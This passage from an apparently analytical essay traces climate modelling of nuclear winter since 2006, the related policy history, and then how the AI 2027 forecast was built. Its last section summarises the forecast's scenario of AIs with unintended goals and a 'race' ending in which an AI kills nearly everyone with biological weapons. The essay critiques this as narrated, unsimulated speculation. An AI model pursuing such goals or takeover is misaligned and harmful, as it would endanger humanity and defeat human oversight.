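The wildfires are strong evidence that smoke from a large fire can reach the stratosphere, and that sunlight can lift it once it is high enough. They provide no measurement of how much of a modern concrete city would burn, how much soot its plastics and furniture would give off, or how often its fires would merge.

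## Climate simulations since 2006 and the present state of the science

In August 2006 Robock, Toon, Turco and Stenchikov, who had all worked on nuclear winter in the 1980s, and two other colleagues submitted two papers about a much smaller war. The world's stock of warheads had fallen to about a third of its 1986 peak, but more countries were acquiring them. India and Pakistan had both tested nuclear weapons in 1998, and the group counted 32 other countries with enough plutonium or enriched uranium to build some.

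Computer models had also improved. The atmosphere in the NCAR and Los Alamos models of the 1980s ended at 20 or 32 kilometres, so smoke could not rise higher, and the runs covered only a few weeks. By 2006 the group could use a NASA model that reached 80 kilometres, included a full ocean and could simulate ten years at a time. Robock, Oman and Stenchikov also wanted to see whether the old results would hold up in a more complete model because they thought the phrase "nuclear autumn" had persuaded some people in policy circles that the theory was wrong (*Nuclear winter revisited with a modern climate model and current nuclear arsenals*, 2007).

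### A hundred small bombs

Toon, Turco and colleagues (2007), in *Atmospheric effects and societal consequences of regional scale nuclear conflicts*, estimated the smoke from a war between two new nuclear powers, such as India and Pakistan. In their scenario, each side explodes fifty 15-kiloton bombs, each about as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb, over the other's most crowded districts. The 100 bombs total 1.5 megatons, or 0.03 per cent of the explosive power in the world's arsenals at the time. Fifty was roughly the number of warheads in the smallest known arsenals, though the group conceded that countries with such arsenals might not be able to deliver them all.

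There was no detailed survey of what could burn in hundreds of cities, so Toon and colleagues inferred the fuel from the number of people. They started from 11 tonnes per person, based on the timber, oil, plastic and asphalt in rich countries around 1980. Each bomb would burn 13 square kilometres, as at Hiroshima, and rain in the rising plume would remove 20 per cent of the soot. If everything in the area burns, about 1.6 per cent of the fuel's mass remains in the air as soot. For a district with 20,000 people per square kilometre, the density of the part of Hamburg that burned in 1943, this gives

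20,000 people per km² × 11 tonnes × 13 km² × 0.016 ≈ 46,000 tonnes of soot per bomb

or 4.6 Tg for a hundred bombs. The group did the sum with population maps and arrived at 1 to 5 Tg for the whole war.

The amount of fuel is the most doubtful number in this product. The example assumes 220 kilograms per square metre of ground. Toon and colleagues cite a survey of Indian office buildings that found about 19 kilograms per square metre of floor, much the same as in Britain. Such offices would have to be nearly twelve storeys high and cover the whole district to hold 220 kilograms per square metre of ground. Cities also contain petrol, vehicles and asphalt roofs, so offices are a poor guide to the total, but masonry and concrete buildings add little fuel of their own. A 1982 study gives some support for higher figures. It estimated 230 to 630 kilograms per square metre within two kilometres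 of the centre of typical American cities, which is almost exactly the area that a Hiroshima-size bomb would burn. Those cities were hypothetical, though, and Karachi may be quite different from an American city.

Robock, Oman and colleagues (2007), in *Climatic consequences of regional nuclear conflicts*, then calculated the effect on the climate. They simulated 5 Tg of soot entering the upper troposphere over Pakistan on 15 May. Sunlight heated the soot, which rose nearly to the top of the stratosphere. Its mass took six years to fall to 37 per cent of the original, compared with one year for volcanic haze and one week for particles in the troposphere. The Earth's average temperature fell by 1.25 °C for several years and was still 0.5 °C below normal after a decade. Rain and snow decreased by about a tenth. In the summer of the following year, most of the grain regions of North America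 and Eurasia were several degrees colder than usual.

The main new result was how long the soot stayed up, and it is hard to check. The model had correctly reproduced how long volcanic haze stays up, but that haze hardly warms in sunlight, so the test has the same limit as the comparison with volcanoes before 1983. Robock and colleagues also put all the soot into a single column of the model's grid, about 440 by 480 kilometres, with 23 grams above each square metre. They acknowledged that such a coarse grid might not represent the rising air properly.

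The researchers also tried other starting positions for the soot. When they spread it in a band around the whole Earth, slightly higher up, it still climbed to the upper stratosphere and lasted even longer. When they started it only one or two kilometres above sea level, half of it disappeared within 15 days and the other half rose into the stratosphere. The smoke over Kuwait in 1991 did not rise into the stratosphere, but those fires would have needed about four years to give off 5 Tg of soot. A cloud of that size may behave differently, though no observation has tested this.

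The 5 Tg case was also the top of the range that Toon and colleagues had estimated. A run with 1 Tg changed temperature and rainfall by about a fifth as much. The temperature change was roughly 0.25 °C, twice the normal year-to-year variation. The paper gave this milder result much less attention. *Environmental consequences of nuclear war* (Toon, Robock and Turco, 2008), published in Physics Today, states in its summary line that such a war "would pose a worldwide threat", without giving a range there.

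### The larger wars

Robock, Oman and Stenchikov used the same model to simulate two wars between the United States and Russia, one producing 50 Tg of smoke and the other 150 Tg. They took these amounts from earlier studies. They estimated that producing 150 Tg would require using every nuclear weapon in the world, and that 50 Tg would require using a third of them.

With 150 Tg, the Earth's average temperature stayed 7 to 8 °C below normal for years, compared with about 5 °C below normal at the depth of the last ice age. Summers became more than 20 °C colder over large areas of North America and more than 30 °C colder over much of Eurasia. In Iowa the temperature dropped below freezing every night for more than a year, and in Ukraine for more than two years. The world received 45 per cent less rain and snow. The effects of 50 Tg were about half as large and lasted about as long.

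The three quantities of smoke are not directly comparable because the 5 Tg run used pure soot, while the larger runs used a mixture of soot, other smoke and dust that absorbs only a third as much light per gram. The fourth column of the table gives the mass multiplied by the absorption per gram, scaled so that the smallest run equals 1.

| Material | Absorption, m² per gram | Time to fall to 37% | Total absorption | Average cooling |
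|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 Tg of soot | 6.2 | 6 years | 1 | 1.25 °C |
| 50 Tg of mixed smoke | 2.0 | 5.5 years | 3.2 | About 4 °C |
| 150 Tg of mixed smoke | 2.0 | 4.6 years | 9.7 | 7–8 °C |

Between the first and second rows, cooling increases roughly in proportion to absorption. Between the second and third, absorption triples but cooling only doubles, because less sunlight remains for the extra smoke to block.

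The 150 Tg run still produces a nuclear winter, which lasts for years instead of months. This is weaker support for the original warning than it appears, because the two groups started the smoke at different heights. In the TTAPS baseline, only 11 of the 225 Tg reached the stratosphere. In the new run, all 150 Tg began in the upper troposphere, above most of the rain, and nearly all of it then rose. Scouras and colleagues found the same change across the literature. Several early studies spread the smoke evenly from the ground up to 9 or 11 kilometres, while later ones placed all of it in the upper troposphere. The 2007 runs therefore do not show how much smoke would reach the upper troposphere, which was the main question left from the 1980s.

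### Los Alamos and Livermore

In *Multi-Decadal Global Cooling and Unprecedented Ozone Loss Following a Regional Nuclear Conflict*, Mills, Toon and colleagues (2014) repeated the simulation of a hundred-bomb war with a model that included atmospheric chemistry, again assuming about 5 Tg of soot. The simulated cooling was 1.1 °C in the first year and reached 1.6 °C after five years, and ozone loss was severe. Groups in Sweden and Switzerland also found global effects. The Swiss group likewise assumed that each bomb would burn 13 square kilometres, so its agreement supports the climate findings but doesn't test the assumption about fires.

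Four years later, Reisner, D'Angelo and colleagues (2018) at Los Alamos simulated the same war with the same climate model as Mills and colleagues but reached the opposite conclusion in *Climate Impact of a Regional Nuclear Weapons Exchange*. They simulated the fireball, the spread of the fire and the rise of the smoke instead of assuming that the soot reached the upper troposphere, then gave the climate model the soot at the resulting heights. The simulated climate changed modestly for a few years, and they considered longer effects unlikely. They wrote that "None of the simulations produced a nuclear winter effect". They also cited large forest fires and volcanic eruptions as evidence that significant global cooling was very unlikely. These comparisons add little, because forest smoke and volcanic haze absorb much less sunlight than soot.

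Robock, Toon and Charles Bardeen replied in 2019 that the simulated fire was "not typical of the type of mass fire likely to result" from an attack on crowded cities. They objected that Reisner's group had assumed too little fuel and that its fire had not become a firestorm. Reisner and his co-authors answered in the same journal with *Reply to comment by Robock et al.* (2019).

A district with less fuel produces less soot, and its fire also gives off less heat per square metre, so the plume stays lower and rain can remove more of the soot. Suppose one modeller assumes a fifth as much fuel as another, and as a result 20 per cent of the soot rises above the rain instead of 80 per cent. The first modeller's climate model will then start with a twentieth as much soot as the second's (1/5 × 1/4). A disagreement about how much fuel houses contain can therefore become a disagreement about whether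 there is any danger to the climate.

Wagman and colleagues at the Lawrence Livermore laboratory then took up the dispute in *Examining the Climate Effects of a Regional Nuclear Weapons Exchange* (2020). They simulated each fire's plume with a weather model, passed the soot on to a climate model, and varied the fuel. ZME Science reported that fires only in suburbs had little or no effect on the climate, but fires in dense city centres could cool the Earth three times as much as the 1991 eruption of Mount Pinatubo. The soot rose higher than in the Los Alamos study, but the changes in climate did not last as long as Mills and colleagues had found.

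| Study of the hundred-bomb war | Fuel | Height of the soot | Effect on climate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mills and colleagues | Dense, inferred from population | Assumed | 1.1 °C of cooling in the first year, 1.6 °C after five |
| Reisner and colleagues | Too sparse, according to Robock's group | Simulated | Modest, for a few years |
| Wagman and colleagues, suburbs | Sparse | Simulated | Little or none |
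| Wagman and colleagues, city centres | Dense | Simulated | Up to three times Pinatubo, but shorter than in Mills |

The Livermore results suggest that both earlier groups could be right about the fire each had in mind. Robock's group had good reason to say that we can learn little about a dense city from a sparse fire, and the war in question was by definition an attack on dense cities. Reisner's group was right that the height of the smoke should be calculated. The remaining questions, which cannot be resolved with another climate model, are how much burnable material there is in the centres of Indian and Pakistani cities and whether it would burn as one fire.

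Ross attributes the disagreement to the scientists' employers. Los Alamos and Livermore design nuclear weapons, and he thinks they have an interest in a strategy that allows the United States to strike first, which would make no sense if the strike caused a famine at home. He quotes Los Alamos climate scientist Manvendra Dubey, who told the National Academies committee in 2023 that the subject had implications for national security and that scientists should be "very even handed". Ross answers that preferring moderate estimates regardless of the evidence is itself a bias. He is right, though preferring severe estimates regardless of the evidence is also a bias.

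Ross's explanation does not fit the results very well, because Livermore has the same interest as Los Alamos and still found a substantial effect from dense cities. The theory's defenders have commitments too, since several have argued publicly for disarmament. His more useful complaint is that the weapons laboratories don't work with the university groups, who learn of the laboratories' research from conferences and journals. If the two sides had agreed on a fuel load before running their models, the dispute of 2018 and 2019 would have been much shorter.

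### From cooling to famine

Whether people outside the war would starve depends on how far harvests would fall, and research on this grew quickly after the foundation Open Philanthropy gave Robock and Toon a grant. One earlier study had suggested that a war between India and Pakistan would cut China's rice production for a decade. *Global food insecurity and famine* (2022), by Lili Xia, Robock, Toon and others in *Nature Food*, gives the best-known estimate of deaths.

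Xia and her colleagues calculated the weather that six amounts of soot, from 5 to 150 Tg, would cause. Crop and fishery models converted the weather into harvests and catches. The group then calculated how many people each country could feed once it had eaten its stores. In a war between the United States and Russia, with 150 Tg of soot, more than five billion people could die. More than two billion could die in a war between India and Pakistan, but that estimate was for a war much larger than the hundred-bomb one.

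These totals are based on the assumption that international trade in food stops. For example, if two countries have 100 million people each, and one can grow food for 150 million and the other for 50 million, trade can feed everyone. Without it, 50 million people starve in the second country while the first has a surplus. The assumption is plausible, since governments often ban exports when food is short. It probably matters most for the smaller amounts of soot, because with 150 Tg harvests would fail in most of the exporting countries too, leaving little to trade.

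The study allowed for some adaptation, such as wasting less food and giving people the grain that normally feeds livestock, and found that this helped only a little in the worst cases. It did not count hardier crops, greenhouses or unusual foods such as seaweed, so a well-organised country might do better than the estimate. However, it also assumed that each country shares out its food efficiently and that farmers still have fuel, fertiliser and working machinery, which makes the result too mild. It is hard to say whether the missing adaptations or these optimistic assumptions affect the estimate more.

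The amount of soot is a bigger source of doubt, because the estimate of five billion deaths applies only if 150 Tg of soot is already high in the atmosphere. News reports that give the death toll without the amount of soot leave out the most important assumption.

### The National Academies and the United Nations

The National Academies committee that reported in June 2025 examined classified computer models of emissions from fires started by nuclear war, then the published research. It did no modelling of its own. It declined to say how each of the four hypothetical wars it considered would affect the climate, so neither side can cite it as having settled the dispute. Its terms of reference did not cover radioactive fallout.

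Some of the committee's findings count against the most severe cases. Many earlier studies had modeled wars with tens of thousands of powerful warheads, far more than countries now have ready to use. Some had assumed that a country would fire its entire arsenal, whereas the committee thought about half was more likely. The 150 Tg run of 2007 assumed total use at a time when the United States and Russia had about 10,000 warheads each. The committee's largest scenario has 2,000 warheads. The smoke would not shrink in proportion, because the first few hundred warheads could burn the largest cities, but 150 Tg is no longer an obvious figure for such a war. Toon and colleagues had argued in 2008 that a few thousand weapons would be enough for a catastrophe.

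The committee also found gaps that could move the results in either direction. Researchers know much less about the fuel in cities than in forests. They do not know how rubble burns compared with standing buildings, or how well fire brigades could work after an attack. The committee called the removal of particles by rain a "major unknown". Predictions about the oceans rely on a single model of the Earth, and most of those studies examined only wars that escalated and struck the cities with the most fuel. The committee warned against predicting damage to ecosystems by reversing the results of global warming research, because warming is gradual and gives wildlife and people time to adapt.

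The committee mainly recommended a series of model comparisons like those used in global warming research, in which several teams run different models with the same inputs, so that any difference in the results must come from the models. The comparison of fire models would supply a low and a high estimate of smoke to the climate modellers, who would supply a range of temperatures to the crop modellers, and so on. This would address the weakness that the Los Alamos dispute exposed, although the committee did not say which of its many recommendations should come first. According to Exchange Monitor's *NNSA and National Academies roll out study on enviro effects*, the committee said at the launch that researchers should concentrate less on extreme cases and more on the "realm of possible outcomes". That is good advice for finding the most likely result, but a government deciding how much risk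 to accept also needs to know how bad the unlikely ones would be.

Little of this work had begun by the autumn of 2026. According to the CISAC announcement of Toon's lecture on 13 October, no federal agency has developed a research programme in 40 years. The announcement also lists what such a programme could do. Satellites can now measure the type and volume of buildings worldwide, which would improve the estimates of fuel. Aircraft have collected new data on how wildfire smoke rises, but nobody has measured the smoke from burning buildings. Toon has defended the theory since 1983, and his list of what is missing largely matches the committee's.

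New studies still take the smoke as an input. The 2026 Exeter simulation, a recent example, produced a result close to the 2007 one.

The United Nations is preparing its own assessment, which the General Assembly voted for in December 2024. China was the only nuclear-armed state in favour, and the United States abstained. A scientific panel is to report on the physical and social effects of nuclear war at local, regional and planetary scale. Ross expects the report in 2027, and in November 2026 Pugwash described the panel's work as still under way. Until the new report is published, any UN finding cited on the subject probably comes from the 1988 report.

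### What the vindication claim can use

The calculation of how smoke would affect the climate has held up well. University groups in several countries have found that a few teragrams of soot in the stratosphere would cool the Earth for years, and Livermore found a substantial, though briefer, cooling when its simulated fires sent enough soot high into the air. Sceptics now mostly dispute the assumptions about the fires. The newer models predict longer cooling than the TTAPS group, which expected the cold to last for months. People who took "nuclear autumn" as a refutation were too quick, because the models behind it could not have followed smoke into the upper stratosphere or run for long enough to show it staying there.

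A fair test of the vindication claim also requires good evidence for the amount of soot, and that evidence is still poor. The estimate for the regional war is based on a fixed quantity of fuel per person, and the estimates for the large war come mostly from the 1980s. The studies that revived the theory were also not fully independent of the original one, since Toon and Turco helped to write both. The Swiss and Swedish work partly makes up for this lack of independence, but only for the later steps.

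The Los Alamos study covered only the small war, so it does less damage to the core claim than its critics and admirers tend to suppose. Robock and Zambri cite a rule that a fire must cover about 50 square kilometres to send soot straight into the stratosphere, and a Hiroshima-size bomb burns a smaller area than that. Toon and colleagues note that a 150-kiloton warhead can ignite 100 square kilometres. Soot from individual fires in a war between the United States and Russia would therefore be more likely to reach the stratosphere, although fires of that size would also spread over suburbs, where there is less to burn.

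The core claim would still hold, in a weaker form, if the smoke estimate were ten times too high, but not if it were a hundred times too high. If only a tenth of the 150 Tg rose high enough, the remaining 15 Tg of mixed smoke would absorb about as much sunlight as the 5 Tg of pure soot in the regional run. In that run, the Earth cooled by 1.25 °C for several years and the main grain regions cooled by several degrees in summer, enough to reduce harvests in countries far from the war. If only a hundredth rose high enough, the cooling would be about 0.1 °C, which is within normal year-to-year variation.

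## What governments did with the theory

Officials in the 1980s had to decide, without the later research, what an unproven catastrophe meant for the weapons they already had. Harris and Raskin believe that the warnings of 1983 helped to change policy. If the warnings did, hearings, budgets, war plans and private papers should contain evidence of it.

### Hearings and research money

Congress took up the subject before most of the public had heard of it. A House subcommittee held a hearing in September 1982 in response to Crutzen and Birks's paper. Early in 1983 the Department of Defense asked the National Research Council for the study that appeared in December 1984, and in August 1983 the Livermore scientists wrote their internal report. *Investigating the Climate Impacts of Nuclear War* (Burr 2024), a collection of declassified documents, reports that a longer version of the TTAPS paper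 was already circulating privately by then. The government's scientists therefore started work because of technical papers, not because of *Parade* or *The Day After*.

The publicity probably did more to interest Congress. Scouras and colleagues list appearances before Congress from May 1984 to March 1985 by Sagan and scientists who disagreed with him, and the Senate Armed Services Committee held two days of hearings in October 1985. Congress also ordered the Secretary of Defense to report on the theory, and later ordered another report. It called for a joint study with the Soviet Union in a law on foreign relations. Scouras and colleagues describe this as a requirement, but the General Accounting Office (1986), which audited the government for Congress, described it in *Nuclear Winter* as a "sense of the Congress" provision, which expresses an opinion and is not binding.

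Federal agencies devoted about $3.5 million to nuclear winter research in the 1985 financial year and planned $5.5 million for 1986. An interagency committee had discussed $50 million over five years, but its final plan proposed nothing beyond 1986. According to a report in *Science* cited by Burr, officials did not want to take the money from existing programmes, and Reagan's science adviser, George Keyworth, would not press them hard to do so. When the auditors called nuclear winter plausible but highly uncertain, the White House science office complained that this gave the theory too much validity and suggested a change of tone, which the auditors refused to make.

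In 1988 a panel working for a White House committee reviewed the SCOPE assessment's volume on farming and ecology. Using models of maize and soya growth, the panel found a high chance of complete crop failure as far south as 36° north, the latitude of Gibraltar, if temperatures fell by 15 °C for even one month of the growing season. In 1986 Schneider had described a July cooling of about that size. The panel thought SCOPE's worst case might grossly underestimate the effects on people, partly because a war would also destroy dams and the means of processing and distributing food. Burr says that the review went unnoticed at the time and that the White House apparently did not publicize it.

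### The Pentagon report of 1985

In 1984 Congress told Caspar Weinberger, the Secretary of Defense, to review the science and evaluate what it implied for nuclear strategy, targeting, arms control and civil defence. He also had to explain how his department would act on the results. His report of March 1985 was 17 pages long and avoided the phrase "nuclear winter".

Weinberger accepted that a major war might lower temperatures over at least the northern middle latitudes. But he wrote that nobody could yet predict, even roughly, how large the change would be, how long it would last or whether it would matter as much as the war's other effects. He concluded that the uncertainty ruled out any change in policy, and that existing policy was sound anyway. The responses he listed were already under way: replacing older weapons, researching missile defence, negotiating reductions and keeping flexible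 targeting options. He also warned against relying on fear of a climatic disaster to deter the Soviet leaders.

He concluded that the effects were too uncertain to justify changing the policy and that the policy was adequate, but the same uncertainty gave him no basis for the second claim. His staff could at least have compared the existing attack options by how many cities each would burn, which did not require a climate model.

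Senator William Cohen, the Republican who had asked for the evaluation, doubted that anyone could have done it in 17 pages. Keyworth called the report "mostly mush". The Los Angeles Times' *Sagan Clashes With Defense Official on ‘Nuclear Winter’ Study* reports that Sagan told a House hearing that month he would have given it a D as a student paper, or a C minus if he was in a good mood. Richard Perle, an assistant secretary of defense, answered that he had not heard a word of science from Sagan. Congress demanded a second report by March 1986. Burr says that key senators also found that one inadequate, and that it is not publicly available.

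War plans are a better test of what the Pentagon believed, because a government that expected its own attack to ruin its harvests would have a strong reason to burn fewer cities. An official on the Joint Chiefs' planning staff told the General Accounting Office that the staff had not issued new guidance in response to nuclear winter and had no plans to. He added that target planners considered only damage from the immediate blast, which meant that they left out both the fires and the smoke. By the late 1980s, planners could have used methods for predicting firestorms developed by the physicist Harold Brode, but military officials turned them down, mainly because blast alone achieved the destruction they required.

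Civil defence was no further ahead. A spokesman for the responsible agency admitted in the Los Angeles Times' *Report Warns Pentagon of Perils of a Nuclear Winter* that the agency "has not gone into the long-range implications". Late in the decade the Pentagon made a serious effort to cut the number of weapons in its war plans, but Burr does not attribute this to nuclear winter.

### One theory, opposite policies

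Sagan used his threshold to argue for cutting arsenals by more than 90 per cent. Scouras and colleagues report that Reagan used nuclear winter to justify his missile defence programme, and that the Department of Defense claimed its arms build-up would prevent nuclear war and therefore nuclear winter. *A Nuclear Winter's Tale* (Badash, 2009) covers this episode. The Soviet government treated the theory as proven. Leon Gouré, a political scientist, told Congress that the only policy conclusion Soviet sources drew from it was that the United States should agree to all Soviet arms-control proposals. He saw no public sign that it had influenced Soviet strategy or civil defence.

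In each case the policy predated the argument. Reagan had announced his missile defence programme in March 1983, seven months before the *Parade* article, and Moscow was defending proposals it already had. Scouras and colleagues likewise count Sagan among those who used the theory to support convictions they already held. Their review gives no example of a prominent person adopting a policy he or she had previously opposed, which we would expect to see if nuclear winter had changed many minds.

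Some Soviet citizens used the theory to criticise their own government. Knoblauch (2014), reviewing an article by the historian Paul Rubinson, describes how Vladimir Brodsky and an independent peace group in Moscow publicised nuclear winter as a danger that transcended ideology. In Rubinson's account, the authorities refused to tell the public about nuclear winter and grew alarmed when activists cited it against Soviet policies. They tried Brodsky for "aggravated hooliganism" and imprisoned him. This is good evidence that the theory gave dissidents an argument, but it does not show that they changed Soviet arms policy.

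### Reagan

Reagan's diary contains the most direct evidence of the film's effect on him. On 10 October 1983, after watching a tape of *The Day After* at Camp David, he wrote that it was very effective and "left me greatly depressed". He added that the country had to do all it could to have a deterrent and prevent nuclear war. The entry shows that he took the film as support for a policy he already had. It is not evidence of his views on nuclear winter, which the film did not depict and which *Parade* did not describe until 20 days later.

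On 14 February 1984 Reagan met Neil Kinnock, the leader of the British opposition. A secret record, which Burr reproduces, shows that Kinnock raised nuclear winter while discussing the spread of nuclear weapons. Reagan later acknowledged that nuclear winter was "theoretically possible". He was being polite to a critic, and the record does not connect the remark with any decision.

Reagan spoke about nuclear winter more strongly in public a year later, in February 1985. He recalled how the eruption of Tambora had cooled the Earth, then asked, "if one volcano can do that, what are we talking about" in a full nuclear exchange. In a transcript from Retro Report, which makes documentaries about past news stories, he warns that "we would wipe out the Earth as we know it". He seems to have taken the theory more seriously than Weinberger, whose report came out the next month. But Weinberger worked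 for him, and Reagan let the report's conclusion stand. He apparently saw no conflict between believing in nuclear winter and keeping his policies.

Harris and Raskin connect the film with the treaty that Reagan and Gorbachev signed on 8 December 1987, which eliminated both countries' intermediate-range land-based missiles. Reagan had proposed the core of the treaty in November 1981, two years before the broadcast. Many people suspected at the time that he had made the offer because Moscow was sure to refuse it, so the film could still have made him keener to reach an agreement. But there is no mention of such a change in any of the three remarks. Other events in autumn 1983 could have had the same effect, including the Soviet shooting-down of a Korean airliner and the war scares in Moscow.

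The treaty's terms also make nuclear winter an unlikely motive for it, since it removed only a few per cent of the two sides' warheads and left both with far more than Sagan's threshold. As late as March 1986, the General Accounting Office saw little sign that the theory had helped bring the two governments back to arms talks.

### Gorbachev

The evidence about Gorbachev matters more, because Moscow had refused Reagan's offer in 1981 and Gorbachev later accepted something close to it. In a September 2000 interview for the online magazine *Salon*, he told the journalist Mark Hertsgaard that Russian and American models of nuclear winter had been "a great stimulus" to act. The physicist Frank von Hippel says in the Retro Report film that Gorbachev has testified to the theory's effect on him, but this is not independent support because it relies on Gorbachev's own account.

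Gorbachev had no obvious need to share the credit with climate modellers, which makes his statement more believable. But he made it almost thirteen years after the treaty, when he had reason to present his concessions as acts of conscience. He also did not say which decision the models had influenced. Knoblauch's review of Rubinson's research mentions no memorandum from 1986 or 1987 citing nuclear winter as a reason for a concession.

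Gorbachev had other good reasons to want the treaty. The Soviet economy was in poor shape, and military spending made it worse. The 1986 Chernobyl accident had shown him what even a small release of radioactivity could do. The treaty would also remove new American missiles in West Germany that could reach Soviet territory within minutes.

In December 1984, three months before Gorbachev took power, American intelligence officers looking for signs of Soviet concern judged Soviet research on nuclear winter to be derivative and limited by slow computers. They expected no change in Soviet weapons policy because the science was not yet convincing. *The Soviet Approach to Nuclear Winter, December 1984*, their assessment, available from The Black Vault, says the leaders' private views were "not known". Given its date, it is weak evidence about Gorbachev. Vitalii Tsygichko, a Soviet scientist, later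 claimed that Soviet military experts had reached similar findings in the 1970s. If he was right, the Soviet Union kept enlarging its arsenal for years after its own experts had described the danger.

Historians disagree about how much the theory mattered. Badash concluded that it had little effect on policy. Rubinson accepts that Congress largely ignored it, but argues that some Soviet leaders, including Gorbachev, listened. He lists nuclear winter among the causes of the Cold War's end, along with human rights, democracy and others. Scouras and colleagues found "no definitive evidence" that nuclear winter significantly affected the arms reductions of the late 1980s. Definitive evidence of what influenced a leader's thinking is hard to find, though, and they reviewed scientific studies, policy papers and government reports, not the Kremlin's archives. Elsewhere they write that the debate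 had essentially no impact on policy, which goes further than their evidence allows. The documents support a smaller effect. The warnings led to hearings and some research funding, and may have strengthened a view that Gorbachev was forming for other reasons.

### Why interest faded

Scouras and colleagues counted the studies that modelled the effects of smoke on climate, together with selected policy papers.

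| Period | Publications | Main sources of money |
|---|---|---|
| 1983–1986 | A peak soon after the TTAPS paper, then a decline | US defence, energy and science agencies |
| 1987–1993 | One or two a year | Mostly governments, including Australia's |
| 1994–2006 | A gap | Almost no research to fund |
| From 2007 | A revival, mainly about India and Pakistan | General science grants, then mostly foundations and campaigning groups |

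Scouras and colleagues think the decline was mainly due to the end of the Cold War, which made a large nuclear war seem very unlikely. That explains the gap after 1993 fairly well, but not the earlier fall to one or two publications a year by 1987, when the Cold War was still under way and the world's arsenals were close to their largest. Researchers had probably done the most obvious calculations by then, and the $50 million programme that might have paid for harder ones never came. Thompson and Schneider's 1986 article also gave officials a reason to think that the worst danger had passed. As Scouras and colleagues acknowledge, the end of the Cold War also doesn't explain why governments stayed uninterested as India, Pakistan and North Korea built up their arsenals.

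Another of their explanations is that the remedies were impractical. Only very deep cuts by every nuclear power could rule out nuclear winter, and many officials thought such cuts would weaken deterrence. Jeremiah Gertler, an analyst at the RAND Corporation, warned in 1985 that if people widely accepted the theory, America's allies might doubt that it would use nuclear weapons to defend them. He suggested using smaller warheads and burrowing warheads, and not targeting the most flammable cities. These steps were more practical than disarmament, but some would have made nuclear weapons easier to use.

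The mixture of science and politics gave officials an excuse to ignore the findings. *Nuclear winter: implications for US and Soviet nuclear strategy*, a RAND paper from the same period, warned that the political atmosphere might prevent sober study of the theory's policy implications. People who make the overstatement claim could fairly cite this as a harm of Sagan's campaign. It is harder to show that the theory lost support because of the campaign. Weinberger accepted that the climate might cool and rejected only the proposed changes in policy, and he would surely have opposed a 90 per cent cut whoever had proposed it.

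Scientific uncertainty is the remaining explanation, and it lasted partly because governments spent so little on reducing it. A White House science official told the General Accounting Office that assessments of the policy implications were four or five years away. By 1990 or 1991 the Cold War was ending, and few officials still wanted the assessments.

When research resumed, funding came from different sources. The National Science Foundation supported the first new studies through grants that were not specifically for nuclear winter. Later funders included a Swiss government task force on disarmament, Swedish Physicians against Nuclear Weapons and Open Philanthropy. The move to private funding was only partial, because the US government's nuclear weapons agency paid for the Los Alamos and Livermore studies and Congress ordered the National Academies review. It left research divided between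 funders who mostly favoured disarmament and an agency that maintains the weapons.

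## How the AI 2027 forecast was built and what its critics found

Like much of the later research on nuclear winter, *AI 2027* came from outside government. It was the first major release of the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit, according to the group's *About Us* page. It appeared on 3 April 2025 under five names. Daniel Kokotajlo had worked at OpenAI and had written a shorter scenario in August 2021, in which he correctly predicted $100 million training runs and sweeping export controls on AI chips. Eli Lifland ranked first on the all-time leaderboard of a forecasting programme at RAND. Thomas Larsen had founded a policy organisation, Romeo Dean was a student at Harvard, and the blogger Scott Alexander rewrote the text to make it more engaging.

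Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote the story one period at a time until they reached an ending, then scrapped it and started again. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which players act out a possible future, and on comments from more than 100 people. They called the task impossible and compared it to predicting how a third world war would go.

Five supplements accompany the AI 2027 story, covering computing power, the arrival of superhuman programmers, the acceleration that follows, the goals of the AIs, and security. Kokotajlo later said that the team worked on the story and the supplements side by side for months, rather than deriving the story from the models. The team took the date from his own estimate at the time, which he had based on general arguments and a crude early version of one model, and used the finished model of dates mostly as a check. He said they would have rewritten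 the story if that model had made 2027 look implausible. A mistake in the model therefore weakens the evidence for the date, but the date depended on it less directly than the TTAPS figure of −23 °C depended on its model of a single column of air.

### Why 2027

The group's most likely year, 2027, was earlier than its median because the forecast had a long tail of later dates. Suppose a forecaster gives 2025 and 2026 together a 10 per cent chance, 2027 a 20 per cent chance, and each later year less than 20 per cent. Then 2027 is the most likely year, but there is a 70 per cent chance that the event comes later.

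At publication, Kokotajlo's median was 2028 and Lifland's was 2030. The site disclosed from the start, in its first footnote, that the story depicts "something like our mode" and that the group's median was somewhat later, according to a comment quoted in *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts*. Kokotajlo and colleagues moved the explanation into the main text on 22 November 2025, more than seven months after publication. Kokotajlo said they had considered setting the story a year later but decided that the rewriting would take too long and would not change its implications.

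Sagan had also put an important qualification in a footnote. The title of *AI 2027* made the problem worse, because anyone who repeated the title also repeated the date.

### From computing power to takeover

The scenario depends on a chain of steps, as nuclear winter does, and the group used different methods for different steps.

| Step | What happens in the story | How the group arrived at it |
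|---|---|---|
| More computing power | OpenBrain trains a model with 200 times as much computation as GPT-4 | A separate forecast, copied into the story |
| Longer tasks, then a superhuman coder | March 2027 | Simulated, with many inputs judged |
| Faster AI research | 5 times as fast at first, later 2,000 times | Judged, partly from surveys of researchers |
| Superintelligence | December 2027 | Simulated, with judged inputs |
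| Misaligned goals | The AIs want things their makers did not intend | Argued in a supplement, then narrated |
| Takeover | The AI kills nearly everyone in mid-2030, in the "race" ending | Narrated |

The quantitative models in *AI 2027* therefore stop at a very capable AI, before the catastrophe, whereas nuclear winter models estimate temperatures and sometimes harvests. Readers have to judge from arguments whether that AI would turn on people. In the race ending, the AI releases a dozen quietly spreading biological weapons and then triggers them with a chemical spray, but no simulation estimates the probability of this.

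The step to a superhuman coder has attracted the most criticism. Under the demanding standard in *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025), the company must be able to use 5 per cent of its computing power to run 30 times as many copies of the coder as it has research engineers, and each copy must finish coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer. The AI Futures Project later adopted a simpler milestone, the automated coder, which only has to replace the company's coding staff.

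Lifland and Jurkovic estimated the date in two ways. One method extends the growth in AI time horizons measured by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. A time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human time, that a model completes at a stated success rate. The simulation starts with Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon in early 2025, which was 15 minutes at 80 per cent success. It doubles that figure repeatedly until it reaches the horizon a superhuman coder would need, then adds a few months for the AI to become fast and cheap enough. It draws most inputs at random from ranges and repeats the calculation many times to produce a spread of dates.

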